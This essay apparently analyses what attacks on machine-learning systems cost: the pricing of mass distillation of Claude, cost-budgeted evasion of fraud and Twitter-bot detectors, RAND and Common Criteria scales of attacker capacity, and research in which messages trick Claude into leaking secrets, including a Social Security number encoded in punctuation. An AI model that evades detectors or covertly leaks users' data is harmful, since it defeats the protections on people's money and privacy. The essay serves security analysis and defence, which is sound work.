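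The exchange lengths in the table are assumptions. The only public clue is the agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests very roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. A coding task can take far more, because the customer's software resends the files and earlier steps with each request.

| Type of exchange | Tokens sent | Tokens received | Price each | Price of 151 million |
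|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question and answer | 500 | 500 | 1.5 cents | $2.3 million |
| Question with long reasoning | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 cents | $12 million |
| One step of a coding task | 20,000 | 2,000 | 15 cents | $23 million |

A reasonable range is therefore $2 million to $23 million, though very long coding sessions could cost more. Sending 100,000 tokens per step would bring the total to $83 million before any discount for repeated text.

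At the same prices, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost between $2,250 and $22,500. By July, if Anthropic's figures are right, DeepSeek was making that many in about four hours.

### What the list price leaves out

The copiers may have paid much less than the list price. The three agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, which makes each token cheaper. Anthropic says that the resellers who supplied access often used stolen cards and customer credentials, in which case somebody else paid part of the bill. Resellers also sell saved conversations, but nobody has published the prices.

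Accounts also cost money. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the June letter cost $20, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would add $500,000, slightly more than the cost of 28.8 million short exchanges at list price. Anthropic bans the accounts it identifies, so an attacker who continues must also pay to replace them.

Training the student on the answers may be one of the smaller expenses. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so for a student that uses 30 billion parameters at a time, one pass over 151 million exchanges of 4,000 tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would take about 75,000 hours, which would cost $150,000 at $2 an hour. Further passes, failed runs and reinforcement learning, in which the student practises tasks and receives scores, would add to the cost.

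The student also has to be a capable language model before the copying starts. DeepSeek says that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it omits the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. An estimate based on queries, by contrast, omits the cost of building the student.

Attackers also have to pay engineers. Anthropic describes one laboratory that made more than 12,000 trial requests, most of them unsuccessful, to learn how to obtain Claude's reasoning before it began a larger campaign. At 15 cents each, the requests would have cost about $1,800, probably much less than the wages of the engineers who designed them. Some development work also fails. According to Anthropic, Zhipu abandoned an attempt to copy the cybersecurity skills of a newer model, Fable, because the safeguards made the answers less useful.

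Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate. The campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service, and using stolen cards is a crime, but an American company may struggle to collect damages from a laboratory in China. If Congress imposed penalties, they could easily exceed the price of the queries.

### More queries than the researchers expected

These campaigns support the critics' claim that real attackers do without the target's gradients. The accused companies needed a large volume of the outputs that every paying customer gets, but not the model's weights or exact parameters.

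But researchers had described this route ten years earlier. They assumed realistic access but underestimated how many queries an attacker would be willing to make. Most of the extraction attacks that Grosse and colleagues counted used at most 100,000 queries, fewer than the smallest campaign Anthropic has disclosed. Many researchers worked hard to save queries, but a company that hopes to sell a competitive language model can afford to waste millions.

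The attackers were also unusual in already having strong models, large computing budgets and expert staff, so the low price of a query doesn't mean that a lone criminal could do the same. With a good public model to start from, a smaller attacker could still copy a narrow skill, as Krishna and colleagues did for a few hundred dollars.

### What the copy lacks

The student model learns from the teacher's answers to a particular set of questions, and it may behave quite differently on others. According to a White House memo of April 2026, as summarised by ASIS International, products built this way may appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. A buyer who looks only at those scores could overestimate the copy.

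Anthropic says the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks do not carry over to a distilled model. This is plausible if the attacker collects mostly coding and reasoning outputs, because the distilled model is then trained on few refusals. But a company could add its own safeguards, so a distilled model doesn't have to lack them.

Claude's full reasoning is also harder to obtain than its answers. Anthropic now returns a summary of the reasoning instead, which gives the student model less to learn from.

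A copied model also goes out of date as newer models are released. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It also cites a suggestion from the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain how Chinese models come so close with less computing power. Nobody has separated that contribution from the companies' own research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not put a precise figure on them. Without that figure, the attack utility (the gain minus the cost) remains unknown, even if the cost estimate of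 $2 million to $23 million is right.

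## Dollar budgets for evading fraud and bot detectors

The gain from card fraud is roughly the amount of the payment, so it is easier to estimate than the gain from copying a language model. If researchers can also estimate the cost of the changes a thief makes to get past a fraud detector, they can work out which attacks are profitable and test the detector against those.

### The cheapest message that gets through

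Researchers were thinking about attackers' costs well before image models became their main target. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, trace the use of game theory in this field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied a spam filter facing a strategic opponent. A year later, Lowd and Meek looked for the cheapest input that evades a classifier. Their cost function, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, describe it, is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature:

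cost = a₁|x₁ − x′₁| + a₂|x₂ − x′₂| + …

Here x₁ is the original value of the first feature, x′₁ is its altered value, and a₁ is the cost of changing it by one unit. In the toy spam filter from the first section, each feature is 1 if the message contains a particular word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose changing "winner" costs the spammer 5, because the advertisement sells less without it, while changing "free" costs 3 and changing "meeting" costs 1. She could get her message through by deleting "winner", deleting "free" or adding "meeting", so she adds "meeting", which costs the least.

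Researchers largely gave up this approach once they discovered how easily small changes fool image models, according to *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023). Every feature of a photograph is a colour value, so there is little reason to assign a higher cost to changing one than another. Researchers also wanted changes that a person wouldn't notice, and the distance between the original and altered images is a convenient but rough measure of how noticeable a change is.

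Neither reason applies to tabular data, where each row might describe a payment and each column a different fact about it. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a detector that looks at the amount of a payment and the device it came from. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone can't sensibly be called a small change or a large one. Raising the amount from $200 to $201 is clearly a small change, but a thief would much rather get $2,000 through if possible.

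### A budget for each target

In a distance-based threat model, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that the detector gets wrong, subject to

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Kireev and colleagues replace this with

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where ε is now an amount of money and c is the total price of turning x into x′. Raising a feature can cost more than lowering it, categories such as device type can have prices too, and the cost adds up as the attacker changes more features. The altered input has to be possible, so a payment can't be negative, but it doesn't have to resemble the original.

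A single budget for all attacks still ignores how much each one is worth. Let g(x) be the attacker's gain if the attack on x succeeds. Her attack utility is then g(x) − c(x, x′), and she goes ahead only if this is at least τ, the smallest profit she will accept:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Rearranging gives

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

This is the cost constraint again, but with a different budget for each target.

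For example, suppose a thief can spend $1 to make a payment appear to come from another device, and $300 to buy an older account with a good payment history. She can also reduce the payment, which costs her a dollar for every dollar she takes off. (These prices are invented.) If she wants a profit of at least $50, she can spend up to $150 on a $200 fraud and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 one.

The detector blocks both payments. It would accept either one from a different device if she also used the older account or cut the amount to $120.

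| Changes | Profit on the $200 fraud | Profit on the $2,000 fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Different device and older account | −$101 | $1,699 |
| Different device and amount cut to $120 | $119 | $119 |

The older account is a waste of money for the small fraud but by far the best choice for the large one. If the bank prepared only for attackers who spend up to $150, it would miss the more damaging attack. Preparing for a budget of $1,950 on every payment would force it to distrust good account histories even on small purchases, where nobody would pay $300 to fake one.

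### Payments, bots and home loans

Kireev and colleagues tested this approach on three public datasets. They based some of the prices on darknet markets and made up others.

| Dataset | Size | Price of changes | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 3,400 accounts | 2.5 cents for likes or retweets per tweet, $2 for tweets or replies | Number of followers |
| Card payments | 600,000 payments | 10 cents for the device type, 20 cents for the email domain, $20 for the card type | Amount of the payment |
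| Home loans | 300,000 applications | From 10 cents for the time of an appointment to $1,000 for a fake diploma, and more for a better credit score | Amount of the loan |

Some of these choices are questionable. Counting followers as the gain means valuing each one at a dollar. Counting the whole loan means assuming that the applicant intends to repay none of it. This explains why the average profit from a successful attack on the loan models was between $400,000 and $600,000.

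Kireev and colleagues base the price of a better credit score on "piggybacking", in which someone pays a person with good credit to share it. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the buyer's score and the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. They chose the $10,000 "for the sake of an example" and admit that the model isn't fully realistic.

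The attacker in these tests cannot see the detector's gradients, but can submit any input and see its exact score. She tries each possible change, keeps the one that improves the score most per dollar, and repeats. On the payment data, this search succeeded more often and at lower cost than a gradient attack the researchers had adapted to tabular data.

The success rates in the table are averages over three undefended models: a weighted sum like the toy spam filter, a set of decision trees, and a neural network.

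| Budget per attack | Card payments | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45.3% | |
| $30 | 56.6% | |
| $1,000 | | 80.2% |
| $10,000 | | 85.4% |
| The attacker's gain | 56.2% | 21.6% |

On Twitter, the attacker's success rate fell from 80 percent to 22 percent when she could spend no more than the account was worth to her. Most of the attacks that fit within the $1,000 budget would therefore probably have lost money.

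For card payments, $10 is enough to change the device and the email domain, but not the card. Those two changes cost 30 cents together, so the 45 percent of attacks that succeeded on a $10 budget each cost 30 cents or less. Changing all three features costs $20.30, and a budget of more than that shouldn't help. The paper reports a 68 percent success rate with unlimited money, but a more thorough version of the search, also with unlimited money, succeeded only about 56 percent of the time, so the 68 percent is probably a mistake.

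The results behind these averages differed widely between models. Against the neural network for payments, the attack succeeded nearly every time and earned $125 on average. The success rate against the simplest model was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was right only 62 percent of the time even without an attack.

These prices cover only the changes to the final input, not the thousands of model runs an attack can need. A thief testing payments on a real bank would have to make purchases, and the bank might cancel her card after a few suspicious ones. If each declined test cost her a $20 card, ten would use up the gain from a $200 fraud. Debenedetti and colleagues' price for flagged queries could be included in c.

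### Why equal protection can fail

Kireev and colleagues also trained models to resist these attacks by repeatedly altering the training examples within a budget and teaching the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Their own search was too slow for this, so they used a faster method based on gradients. To make gradients usable, the method allows impossible mixtures, such as a device that is half iPhone and half Android, which overstates what an attacker can do.

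They compared models trained with one budget for every target to models trained with the budget g(x) − τ. The fixed-budget models worked well against attackers with the same budget, but failed when the attacker spent much more than the budget assumed in training.

Training the home-loan model with the same attack budget for all applications hardly helped against profit-seeking attackers. One model, trained for a budget of $4,000, even let the attacker make more profit than the undefended model did. That budget is far too low for a fraudulent loan of $500,000 and unnecessarily high for one of $3,000, so the training makes the model less accurate on small loans for no benefit and leaves large ones exposed.

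The varying budget concentrates protection on the most valuable targets. With τ set at $1 million, the training ignores every loan up to that amount, because the attacker couldn't make the required profit from them. It still cut attacks' success by 40 percent without making the model less accurate. These models also resisted attackers with a fixed budget better than undefended models, so Kireev and colleagues recommend this kind of training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

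A simpler defence is to remove every feature the attacker can change. She then can't pay to change the model's output, but the model loses whatever it could have learned from those features.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without the changeable ones | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

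For Twitter bots, removing the features works so well that the researchers didn't train a defended model. For home loans, it leaves the model only slightly better than guessing. For card payments, training the model against an attacker with a fixed budget of $30 was worse than removing the features. This makes sense because an attacker with $30 can change all three features, so the model can't rely on any of them.

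### Costs without dollar signs

A defender who doesn't know the prices may still know which changes are harder than others. Chen and colleagues therefore sort changes into four cost classes (negligible, low, medium and high) and allow the attacker larger changes where the cost is lower. They classify increases and decreases in a feature's value separately. For example, a spammer can easily send fewer tweets, but sending many more would draw attention to her account.

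Chen and colleagues used this to train groups of decision trees, which many security products rely on. A decision tree sorts examples by applying a series of tests, such as whether an account has sent more than 100 tweets. An attacker can change the outcome by moving her input across one of these thresholds. For each possible threshold, the method finds the training examples that could cross it at an acceptable cost and puts them on whichever side makes the threshold separate the two classes less well. It then picks the threshold that still separates them best.

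They tested the method on about 420,000 tweets containing links, some of which led to spam. Three of the 25 features were expensive to change in at least one direction. One was the average number of web addresses on each server that hosts the final spam page. To lower that average without sending less spam, a spammer has to rent more "bulletproof" servers, whose operators tolerate illegal content.

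An attacker with perfect knowledge found the cheapest way to evade each model. The costs below are in relative units, and the limits are percentages of each feature's range.

| Training | Accuracy | Harmless tweets flagged | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Same 3% limit for every feature | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Same 10% limit for every feature | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
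| Limits from 0 to 8%, depending on cost | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Limits from 0 to 12%, depending on cost | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |

Chen and colleagues report that evading their best model costs 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinarily trained one. Evading the model trained with the same 10 percent limit for every feature costs 15.6 times as much, but that model also flagged 12 percent of harmless tweets. It is fairer to compare the model with limits from 0 to 8 percent with the one with the 3 percent limit. The model with varied limits was more accurate and about a quarter more expensive to evade, so information about relative costs did help.

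Relative costs can't show whether an attack is profitable. An increase of 10.6 times could mean going from one cent to 11 cents, which would deter hardly anyone, or from $100 to $1,060. Chen and colleagues would have to price at least one of the changes to find out which.

### Computing time as part of the budget

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) keeps the usual measures of how far an attack changes the input and adds the computation the attack requires. Some attacks compute how each feature affects the score of every possible answer, rather than just one overall loss, so their computation grows with the number of features times the number of answers. Such an attack can need far more computation on a model with 1,000 possible answers than on a model with two, even if it changes the input by the same distance.

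Sheatsley and colleagues split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, nearly all of them new. The best attack depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and whether the target had a defence. A faster attack may therefore be the better choice for an attacker with little computing power, even if it makes larger changes to the input.

Computing time is easy to convert into money, but for fraud it is usually a small part of the cost. Kireev and colleagues say that generating one of their attacks can take seconds. If a computer costs $2 an hour, ten seconds cost about half a cent, while changing the card costs $20. Computing matters more when attackers have to train substitute models, as in the attack on Gmail's file sorter, or when they earn only a fraction of a cent per attack.

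### Paying once and paying every time

Samsinger and colleagues separate an attacker's initial costs from her running costs. Initial costs include studying the target, collecting data, training a substitute model and paying skilled people, so they largely correspond to development cost. Running costs, such as computing and query fees, recur with each attack. Her total utility is

utility = total reward − initial costs − running costs

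Repeating the attack is worthwhile if its success rate exceeds

(running cost + loss from a failure) / (gain from a success + loss from a failure)

If each attempt costs an attacker $1, a failure costs another $9, and a success brings in $191, the attacker breaks even when 5 percent of attempts succeed (10/200). Samsinger and colleagues argue that penalties and running costs are usually so low compared with the gain that almost any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile.

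This formula leaves out the initial costs because the researchers assume that the attacker pays them whether or not she attacks. That is reasonable if her tools already work. An attacker who hasn't started yet also has to consider whether she will attack often enough to recover the money. In the same example, with a success rate of 10 percent, she would earn an average of $10 per attempt, so she would need 1,000 attempts to recover a development cost of $10,000. A defence that made her rebuild her tools every 500 attempts would therefore make the attack unprofitable, even though each attempt would still earn money.

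The defender's side of the model resembles Raff and colleagues' calculation. Samsinger and colleagues apply it to the image model that Mądry and colleagues defended, a defense that lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. The undefended version makes fewer errors overall unless attackers submit more than about 17 percent of the pictures. Their share may be as low as 1 percent, so a company could sensibly leave its model undefended even if everyone who can attack it did so. The break-even share would again be lower if a missed attack cost more than an ordinary error, as a missed fraud usually does.

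### From cost to a decision

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a framework with three steps for deciding whether to build a defence:

- The attacker's benefit and cost determine how likely the attack is.
- The likelihood and the damage determine the risk.
- The risk and the cost of the defence determine whether to build it.

They use rough levels such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers. The $2,000 fraud from the earlier example has a high benefit and a low cost, so it is very likely. If the bank expects 300 such frauds a year, its risk is $600,000 a year. A defence that stops half of them is worth using if it costs up to $300,000 a year, counting engineers' wages, computing, and the loss of honest customers who leave after the bank declines their cards.

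The attacker's gain and the defender's loss often differ, so the framework considers them separately. A thief who uses a stolen card to buy a $2,000 laptop may sell it for only $1,000. The bank should use the $1,000 to judge whether she will attack and the $2,000 to calculate the damage. Kireev and colleagues use the full payment as the gain, so they may overestimate what this thief would spend on an attack.

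The framework also needs an estimate of human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest measuring how long it took to write an attack's code, for example from the dated record of changes to the code. They call this imperfect, and it would probably miss time spent reading or thinking and count days when nobody worked. The person-days from the phishing contest also count idle days.

### Do defenders have to guess the prices?

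An obvious objection to all of this is that a bank doesn't know what a thief pays for a card or an old account. Kireev and colleagues reply that the bank doesn't need the exact prices, only a lower bound. If its estimate c_low is never higher than the real cost c, then for every attack that the thief can afford,

c_low(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′) ≤ ε

A model that resists every attack costing up to ε at the estimated prices therefore also resists every attack the thief can afford at the real prices. Someone still has to choose ε, as they do when attacks are limited by distance instead of cost.

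However, the bank has to find a lower bound on the price of every change an attacker could make. The payment experiment prices three features and treats the rest as impossible to change, in effect giving them an infinite price. If a thief finds a cheap way to change a fourth feature, the guarantee no longer holds. The bank also needs an upper bound on the thief's gain, because a thief with more to gain can afford to spend more. If the bank can only test the model against known attacks, it can't be sure that the model resists every attack within the budget.

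Setting the estimate too low can also make the model less accurate. If the bank prepares for a $10 budget and believes that a card costs $20, the model can still rely on the card type. If the bank lowers its estimate to $5 to be safe, $10 is enough to change all three features, and the model can't safely use any of them. Accuracy could then fall from 75.5 to 68.5 percent. Zero is always a correct lower bound, but a bank that uses it has to give up every feature that an attacker can change.

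Defenders also can't easily tell whether a cost estimate is low enough. A darknet price shows what one seller charged at one time, and another may charge less. Even when an attack succeeds, somebody may know a cheaper one. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the defender has to estimate the attacker's aims, prices, budget and gains, and call these strong assumptions. They ask for defences that still work when the estimates are wrong.

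Until such defences exist, the bank could calculate how the model performs at several card prices, such as $5, $10 and $20, and check whether its decision changes. If the defence is worth building at all three, the exact price doesn't matter. Where the changeable features add almost nothing, as with the Twitter bots, the defender can drop them instead of estimating prices.

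## How the published costs compare and what they leave out

Published costs of attacks on machine learning range from a few cents to millions of dollars, but they cover very different things. Some researchers reported what they had paid, some multiplied a number of queries by a list price, and some chose a plausible figure.

One recent price concerns AI assistants that hold private information. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a secret number and told them not to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests, but when asked for a list of random numbers, most avoided the secret one, which helped to give it away. An attacker can exploit this by giving the public version of a model many secrets of her own and training a small program, called a decoder, on its answers. She then uses the decoder to guess a victim's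 secret from what the victim's assistant writes.

| Attack | Price | Date | Source of the figure | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M for a year | $60 | July 2023 | Calculated from list prices | Domain names |
| Recovering the last layer of ada and babbage | $4 and $12 | 2024 | Measured | Queries |
| Recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $8,000 | 2024 | Estimated | Queries |
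| Copying a model that classifies reviews | $62 | 2019 | Calculated from prices of similar services | Queries |
| Poisoning LLaMA 2 with medical misinformation | Under $100 | 2025 | Estimated | Writing articles |
| Controlling 0.01% of a hundred million phones | $250,000 | 2021 | Estimated at $25 per phone | Phones |
| Changing the device and email domain of a card payment | 30 cents | 2023 | Darknet prices and assumptions | Changes to the payment |
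| Collecting 151 million answers from Claude | $2 million to $23 million | February 2026 | List prices and assumed lengths | Queries |
| Recovering a two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 | $134 | 4 August 2026 | Measured tokens at list prices | Queries for building the decoder |

None of these figures includes the attacker's working time, failed attempts or risk of being caught. Most also leave out computing costs. The $134, for example, excludes the processors that Fairoze and colleagues used to train their decoders.

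Two of the most realistic attacks, the phishing pages that got past seven detectors and the malicious PDF that Gmail delivered, are missing from the table because nobody priced them. Their main cost was probably skilled labour. Attacks are easier to price when a company publishes a price list, so most published figures are for attacks in which the attacker pays a fee.

### Grading attackers by people, time and money

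A price alone doesn't show who could carry out an attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of attackers' "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of an AI company's unpublished techniques.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
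|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools |
| 3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
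| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The limits apply to a single operation, and each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it. Level 3 also covers insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have less money and expertise but already have access. RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification, because real attackers' money, skill, staff, access and infrastructure vary independently.

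Buying the LAION-400M domains fits RAND's level 1 because it costs $60 and one person could probably do it in several days. If the attacker first trains a model to check that the poisoned images work, renting the processors could cost more than $5,000, which would put the attack at level 2. The attacker also needs to know something about image datasets, whereas the levels describe expertise in security and espionage. RAND designed the levels for the theft of model weights and left out the poisoning of training data, which seldom helps a thief, so this score uses the scale for something it wasn't designed to measure.

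Recovering ada's last layer also fits level 1. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the estimated $2,000 in fees fits level 2, but the three months of queries fit level 3. Whoever assigns the score has to decide whether three months of unattended computer time should count as three months of the attacker's time. Inventing the attack took 14 researchers, more than level 3 allows, though nobody has reported how long each of them worked.

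The scale is a poor fit for distillation. If the 151 million answers from Claude cost $23 million, the campaign cost more than twice the level 4 budget. Yet the accused company needed only a paying customer's access, though in huge volume, and none of the powers of an intelligence agency.

Experts also disagree about what each level can achieve. RAND asked them how likely a single operation at each level would be to succeed with each of 38 methods of stealing weights, and their answers varied more for levels 4 and 5 than for the lower levels. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific methods, such as extraction and distillation, was very uncertain. The published scores are a rough summary of the experts' opinions rather than an average.

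The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for the 2026 study judged some methods feasible even at level 1. These included using exposed passwords, finding badly configured systems, deceiving employees and getting information from former ones. Such methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes. Learning a model's width from an engineer may therefore cost less than the $800 in queries it took to find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

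### Adding points in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as smartcards, grade an attack by the effort it takes. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, which adapts the standard's evaluation manual to one kind of computer system, lists five factors of that effort: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The window of opportunity is how much access to the target the attacker needs and how hard that access is to get.

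An evaluator gives points for each factor and adds them up. A higher total means a harder attack. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure devices, lists the range of points for four of the factors.

| Factor | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
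| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

The attacks on LAION-400M and ada could score as follows. Each can start from an ordinary computer, so equipment scores zero.

| Factor | Buying LAION-400M domains | Repeating the attack on ada | Inventing the attack on ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 8 |
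| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 27 |

The zeros for knowledge are easy to defend, because the dataset's list of addresses was public and the attacker on ada knew nothing about the model's weights. The scores for expertise are more doubtful. Carlini and colleagues describe the poisoner as "relatively unskilled", but she has to write or find software that checks millions of domains. An evaluator who thinks this requires a programmer would add a few points.

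The 19 points for inventing the attack on ada apply only if the work took more than six months, which the researchers don't report. The window of opportunity was unlimited only while OpenAI's interface returned the information the attack needed. After the company changed the interface, the same attack would have scored higher or become impossible, so points, like prices, can go out of date.

The attack on ada scores 27 if the evaluator counts the work of inventing it, and 1 if not. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) deals with this by scoring an attack in two phases: identification, which covers finding the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation, which covers repeating it, perhaps with a script published online.

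According to GlobalPlatform's comparison, the smartcard method gives 6 points if identification takes more than four months, but 10 if exploitation takes that long. For ada, identification might score 6 for time and 7 for expertise, while exploitation might score 3 for taking less than a day. The total of 16 again leaves out equipment and difficulty of access.

Adding the points for the two phases hides which phase is hard. An attack with 3 points for identification and 13 for exploitation would also score 16, but it would remain hard to repeat after publication, whereas anyone could repeat the attack on ada. This matters less for smartcards if an attacker has to obtain each card and work on it separately. GlobalPlatform notes that for connected devices, remote attacks are usually of much greater interest and attacks that scale are "catastrophic". It adds that the existing methods hardly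 cover attacks with several parts, such as the one on Gmail, where the PDF had to fool the file sorter and get past other checks.

Some of the smartcard rules would be useful for machine learning. A later edition, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, has a section on samples with known secrets, copies of the product that an attacker can practise on. Fairoze and colleagues' attacker similarly practises on a public model that holds secrets she chose herself. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also treats access to samples as a factor.

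The points aren't a unit of anything, so an attack with 20 points isn't twice as hard as one with 10. But to assign them, the evaluator has to consider time, skill and inside knowledge, which the price of queries doesn't include.

### Maximum and minimum prices

Let C be the cost of the cheapest attack that achieves a particular result. If a researcher achieves it for p dollars, then

C ≤ p

A defender who claims that nobody can do it with a budget of B has to show that

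C > B

Even a hundred expensive attacks can't prove a defender's claim that a model is expensive to attack, because somebody may find a cheaper method, and one is enough to disprove the claim. Carlini and colleagues found several ways to recover a language model's scores without seeing any log-probabilities. The simplest took 10 queries per score, another took 5.4, and the best took 3.7. If they had stopped at the simplest, the published attack would have needed 2.7 times as many queries, but the model would have been no more secure.

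The $60 for LAION-400M may also be higher than necessary. Carlini and colleagues asked for the prices of only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, so the rest could include a cheaper combination of domains. They also didn't consider breaking into websites or tampering with downloads in transit.

But p is a maximum only for the costs it includes. The $60 is a maximum for domain fees alone. If the attacker also spends five days programming, at the $200 a day assumed earlier, the attack costs $1,060. A published price can therefore be too low because it omits some costs and too high because a cheaper method exists, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

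Minimum prices are much rarer, because they require an argument about every possible attack. Carlini and colleagues give a minimum in queries. They calculate that their best method without log-probabilities is within a factor of two of the theoretical optimum, so any method that recovers scores equally precisely through that interface would need at least about 1.85 queries per score. A defender could multiply this by the price per query to get a minimum bill, but that minimum would not apply to someone who breaks into the company or bribes an employee.

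Fairoze and colleagues overstate their results for the models that resisted their attack. They report that the attack never did better than chance on two-digit secrets at any budget they tested, and conclude that "no amount of spending" would make these models leak. Their tests show only that these decoders failed with those amounts of data. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that both resistant models did leak a little at one and two digits. In another test, they guessed a one-digit secret from the length of GPT-5.4 nano's answers and were right 26 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

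Published costs are also a poor guide to the minimum cost of an attack, because attackers don't publish their methods. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A bank can therefore use a published price to show that a defence is too weak, but it can't assume that an attacker would have to pay at least the lowest published price.

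### Paying for development once

Leaving aside penalties for failure, the earlier break-even calculation can be written for any attack. If an attack costs D to develop and m to repeat, succeeds with probability s, and earns g when it succeeds, the attacker breaks even after

n = D / (s × g − m)

attempts, provided that s × g is greater than m.

Fairoze and colleagues report what it cost to recover a four-digit code held by Claude Opus 4.6. A decoder trained on answers to a fixed prompt recovered the code 44 percent of the time, using 10,000 queries that cost $250. In an adaptive version, the attacker asks for numbers that begin with the digits guessed so far. This succeeded 82 percent of the time but needed 200,000 queries, which cost $4,994.

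Suppose, using invented values, that each code is worth $20 to the attacker and reaching each victim's assistant costs $1. The table counts only the query fees as development costs.

| Method | Average profit per victim, before development | Victims needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | $7.80 | 33 |
| Adaptive prompts | $15.40 | 325 |

The fixed prompt breaks even sooner, but the adaptive method earns more in total once there are about 625 victims. If the adaptive software took an extra 20 days to write, at $200 a day, that number would rise to about 1,150. Leaving out labour could therefore lead a defender to expect the wrong attack.

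The $250 also seems to cover queries for only one prompt. The researchers tried 18 and reported the best result. If each prompt cost about the same, trying all of them would have cost about $4,500. The next attacker can skip most of this work by reading the paper.

The example depends even more on the success rate. In a separate test, the team put the code in a file of personal notes that also contained other numbers, and recovered it from Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.3 percent of the time. At that rate, the average victim would bring in 6 cents and cost $1 to reach, so the attack would lose money however many victims there were. The tests may differ in other ways, but a price is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which the attack worked.

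RAND makes a similar point about governments that keep tools ready for use. In its example, an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser costs an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop. An attacker who uses the flaw on 50 targets pays an average of $10,000 per target. She can add another target without paying for the flaw again, though she has to do the work of using it and risk exposing it. A company with $100,000 worth of secrets therefore can't assume that the $500,000 price will deter her.

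The published cost of building a model can also cover a single run and leave out the work behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million covers only the computing for V3's final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. They cite analysts who estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

### Are attackers' hours getting cheaper?

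Language models have made some work cheaper. The estimate for poisoning LLaMA 2 works out to less than a quarter of a cent per article, which no human writer could match. Attackers can also use language models to improve an attack. Fairoze and colleagues trained a small language model to write messages that trick an AI assistant into encoding a user's Social Security number in the punctuation of its replies. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the first digit this way in 68 of 70 trials, and the other eight digits in 52 of those 68.

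The automated search probably saved labour, because a person would otherwise have had to find such messages by trial and error. But the team doesn't report how many hours the search took to set up, or how long a person would have needed. They also don't price this attack, although it is more harmful than the ones they do price. None of the attacks in the table comes with a comparison of the hours needed with and without an AI system, so the size of any saving is unknown.

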